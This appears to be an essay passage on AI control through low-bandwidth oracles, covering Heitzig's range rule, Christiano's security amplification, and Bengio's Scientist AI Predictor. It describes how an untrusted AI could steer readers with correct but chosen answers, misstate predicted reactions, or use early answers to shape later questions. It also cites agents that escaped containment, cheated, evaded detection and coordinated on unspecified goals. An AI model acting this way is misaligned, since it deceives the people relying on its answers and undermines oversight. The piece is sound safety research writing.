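If an oracle must give an answer that stays correct after people read it, it can again have several answers to choose from. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and investors will see the answer. An answer of 10%, 80% or 90% would become correct once announced. Choosing among the three gives the oracle about 1.6 bits of influence over her company.

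Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range, computed by a fixed rule. In simple cases, the calculation starts with what would happen if the oracle gave no answer, then finds what would happen if people heard that figure, and repeats until the range stops growing. For the company above, the figures run 6, 7.8, 8.88 and so on towards 10.5, so the report would be "6 to 10.5". The rule gives the oracle no choice of answer, but it relies on honest predictions of how people would react to each possible report. An untrusted oracle could shift the range by misstating those reactions, and people can check only the reaction to the report it actually gives.

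| | Low-bandwidth oracle | Counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|---|
| What the design limits | Which answers are possible | When an answer can earn a reward |
| Danger it removes | A message crafted to manipulate its reader | Any reward for manipulating the reader |
| Danger that remains | A permitted answer chosen for its effects | An AI with goals other than its reward |
| Length of answers | A few bits | No limit |
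| Suitable questions | Those with a list of harmless answers | Those whose outcome software can measure when nobody has read the answer |

Only the low-bandwidth design treats the oracle as fully untrusted. The counterfactual design assumes that the oracle pursues only its reward, and it also requires discipline from users. After an answer is erased, they must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might predict this and base its answer on what people will do after reading the second oracle's answer. And if the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment even when nobody has seen the answer.

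### An overseer who reads very little

In *Universality and security amplification*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defines an *attack* as a series of messages that makes a person stop behaving cooperatively, such as a clever argument for sabotaging a project. Asking ten copies of the same person wouldn't protect against such an argument, because it would work on all ten.

*Security amplification* means combining many such people into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. The group breaks a large question into small ones, and each member sees only a small piece. To decide whether to sign a 50-page contract, one member might read a single clause and say whether it sets a deadline. Another might learn only that the deadline is 30 days and say whether that is long enough. This approach is also called *low-bandwidth oversight*, because each overseer sees so little information.

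Christiano measures the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log μ(Q),

where μ(Q) is the chance of producing Q by picking questions at random using harmless methods. With base-2 logarithms, a question that would come up once in a million tries has a complexity of about 20 bits. If the group can break every question into pieces simpler than the simplest attack, no member ever sees an attack. Building groups out of groups should then raise the complexity of the simplest attack further each time.

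A piece is usually simpler than the question it came from because many questions share it. "When did this happen?" could be part of thousands of historical inquiries. Christiano calculates that if each question splits into 16 pieces, each piece has to leave out about 5 bits of information about the original. He is sure his definition of complexity isn't the right one and expects someone to find a better one.

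People could also search for attacks directly. One person who writes a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce 2 million. Christiano thinks a deliberate search would find attacks at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, so a small team could do the work of testing 100 million random questions. He felt "pretty safe" assuming that a set of 10^8 possible questions contains no attack, and "pretty unsafe" assuming the same of 10^30. A set of 10^8 corresponds to about 27 bits, or two words from a vocabulary of 10,000, and a set of 10^30 to about 100 bits, or seven or eight words. These figures are intuitions about a careful, well-briefed person, not measurements.

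Sampling is also weaker than trying every message, because a capable AI wouldn't choose its messages at random. At Christiano's rate, checking every message on a 20-bit channel would take one person about five years. A 27-bit channel would take about 670 years of work, and people would probably react differently to the last message than to the first.

#### Judgements that don't come apart

Some skills may not divide into small pieces. Christiano credits Wei Dai with the example of translation. A translator who learned French from thousands of examples may be unable to explain how they use that knowledge, except by translating whole sentences. If the work is split among a group and no member is allowed to read a whole sentence, the translation gets worse. Christiano says that after enough rounds of splitting, the group may not know French and may only be able to recommend a dictionary.

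He is willing to accept this loss. He hopes that enough copies of such an "impoverished overseer" could still reason their way to very sophisticated conclusions and learn to make good use of outside experts. But consulting an expert means trusting what the expert says, which brings back some of the risk that the small pieces were meant to remove.

A group can also go wrong even when every member behaves well. In Christiano's example, one member answers "What does the user want?" and another answers "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both questions seem harmless, but the group is pursuing a description of the user's wishes that may be mistaken. Christiano later concluded that *meta-execution*, his specific method for splitting up questions, can't work on its own, though he still found the general approach plausible.

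### How much room does persuasion need?

A bare yes normally leaves an AI no room to flatter, threaten or argue, but the person's question can give that yes enough meaning to do harm. If a business owner asks whether her partner is planning to cheat her, a false yes could end the partnership. The vetting therefore has to cover the question as well as the list of answers. As one precaution, the owner can write down what she will do after each possible answer before she hears it, and drop the question if either plan would do serious damage if the answer were false.

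Many short answers also add up. A hundred yes/no questions allow 100 bits, the amount that made Christiano uneasy. The comparison slightly overstates the risk of short answers, since the AI can't turn them into sentences of its own, but it can use early answers to influence what people ask later. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking each answer, rewarding it and ending the episode before asking the next question. This works for next week's share prices, but a question about the climate in 2050 would delay the next question by decades.

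An AI that never lies can still choose which truth to tell. Suppose a plan for a new power station has eight real weaknesses and an engineer asks the AI to name one. The AI has 3 bits of influence over what she fixes first, and a fact-checker would find nothing wrong with its answer. Asking a separate yes/no question about each weakness raises the capacity to 8 bits but leaves a truthful AI no choice, because each question has only one true answer. However, the engineer has to think of the possible weaknesses first, and she may have consulted the AI because she couldn't.

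People will also want reasons. A surgeon is unlikely to operate just because a machine answered yes, but an explanation in free text would undo the limit. In some fields, though not for a surgeon's decisions, software can read the explanation instead. A proof checker such as Isabelle can check a proof of any length and report only whether it is valid, so the person receives one bit and has good grounds to believe it.

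### What short answers cost

Extracting a 500-token answer from an oracle with yes/no questions would take about 500 questions, if the text has 1 bit of entropy per token and every question is as informative as possible. At ten seconds per question, that is about 83 minutes for a page that an ordinary chatbot writes in seconds. A company that used only yes/no answers for all its work would quickly lose customers to competitors without that restriction.

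AI developers let their models write at length, run programs and use websites, rather than restricting them to answers of a few bits. Yoshua Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. Restricting those agents to yes/no answers would have prevented most of this, but also the work people wanted from them.

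A few bits from a very capable model can still help a lot when a weaker, more trusted model writes the answer. For example, Claude Haiku improved its answers by asking Claude Opus ten yes/no questions. But this method helped less on harder tests, where a stronger model is most needed.

Restricting answers to a few bits sacrifices much less usefulness if people keep their ordinary models for most work and use the short-answer interface only for a few decisions where a mistake would do serious harm. For example, whether to install a software update on a hospital's computers is already a yes-or-no question, and a one-minute check is a minor delay. For decisions like this, the limit seems well worth having, as long as a false answer is also tolerable.

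### A predictor that answers with a probability

The closest current proposal is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio launched in 2025 (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*, 2026). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its central component, the Predictor, which receives a statement and some context and estimates the probability that the statement is true. Separate software then releases the estimate or returns "no prediction".

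If that software rounded each estimate to a whole percentage, it would have 102 possible outputs, or about 6.7 bits. Bengio and colleagues don't propose such a limit, and a probability with many decimal places could carry far more bits.

The output is narrower when the Predictor guards another AI. *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (Digital Journal, 2026) describes this use as watching, judging and blocking the models that companies already run. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes a software patch and the Predictor forecasts its likely consequences. Ordinary code can then compare the estimated risk with a threshold and allow or block the patch. This decision is one bit, but allowing the patch releases all of it. Heitzig suggests estimating a range for the risk and adding a third option, deferring the decision, which increases the output to about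 1.6 bits.

#### Safety from training instead of narrowness

Bengio and colleagues base their safety argument on how the Predictor learns, not on how little it can say. Its training data separates facts from claims. A company's statement that its product is safe counts as evidence that the company said so, and the Predictor has to judge separately whether it is true. Training also never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it, so there is no direct pressure to steer the world. Their main result is

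P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among all those with a similar training error, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. This bound, C × R, has the same form as 2^k × p, but C accounts for the effect of training, while 2^k accounts for the attacker's choice of message. A designer can count the possible messages, whereas Bengio and colleagues can only argue that C and R are small.

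They expect R to be small because the harms they consider require either very large errors or many false reassurances that fit together. The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or prompt injection. It also doesn't fully settle whether the Predictor could hold knowledge that it never expresses. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier account of the proposal, acknowledges that even a well-meant prediction can change what it predicts.

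A limit on the output would still hold if the argument about training turned out to be wrong, so a cautious operator could use both. But the Predictor can also return the chain of statements behind its estimate, which Bengio and colleagues want people to be able to audit. Those statements are free text from the component that the limit is meant to contain. A hospital could have one team read them and a second team, which sees only the verdict, decide whether to install the update. The readers might still be persuaded, but they could not install anything themselves, and the hospital would have to limit what they could tell the second team.
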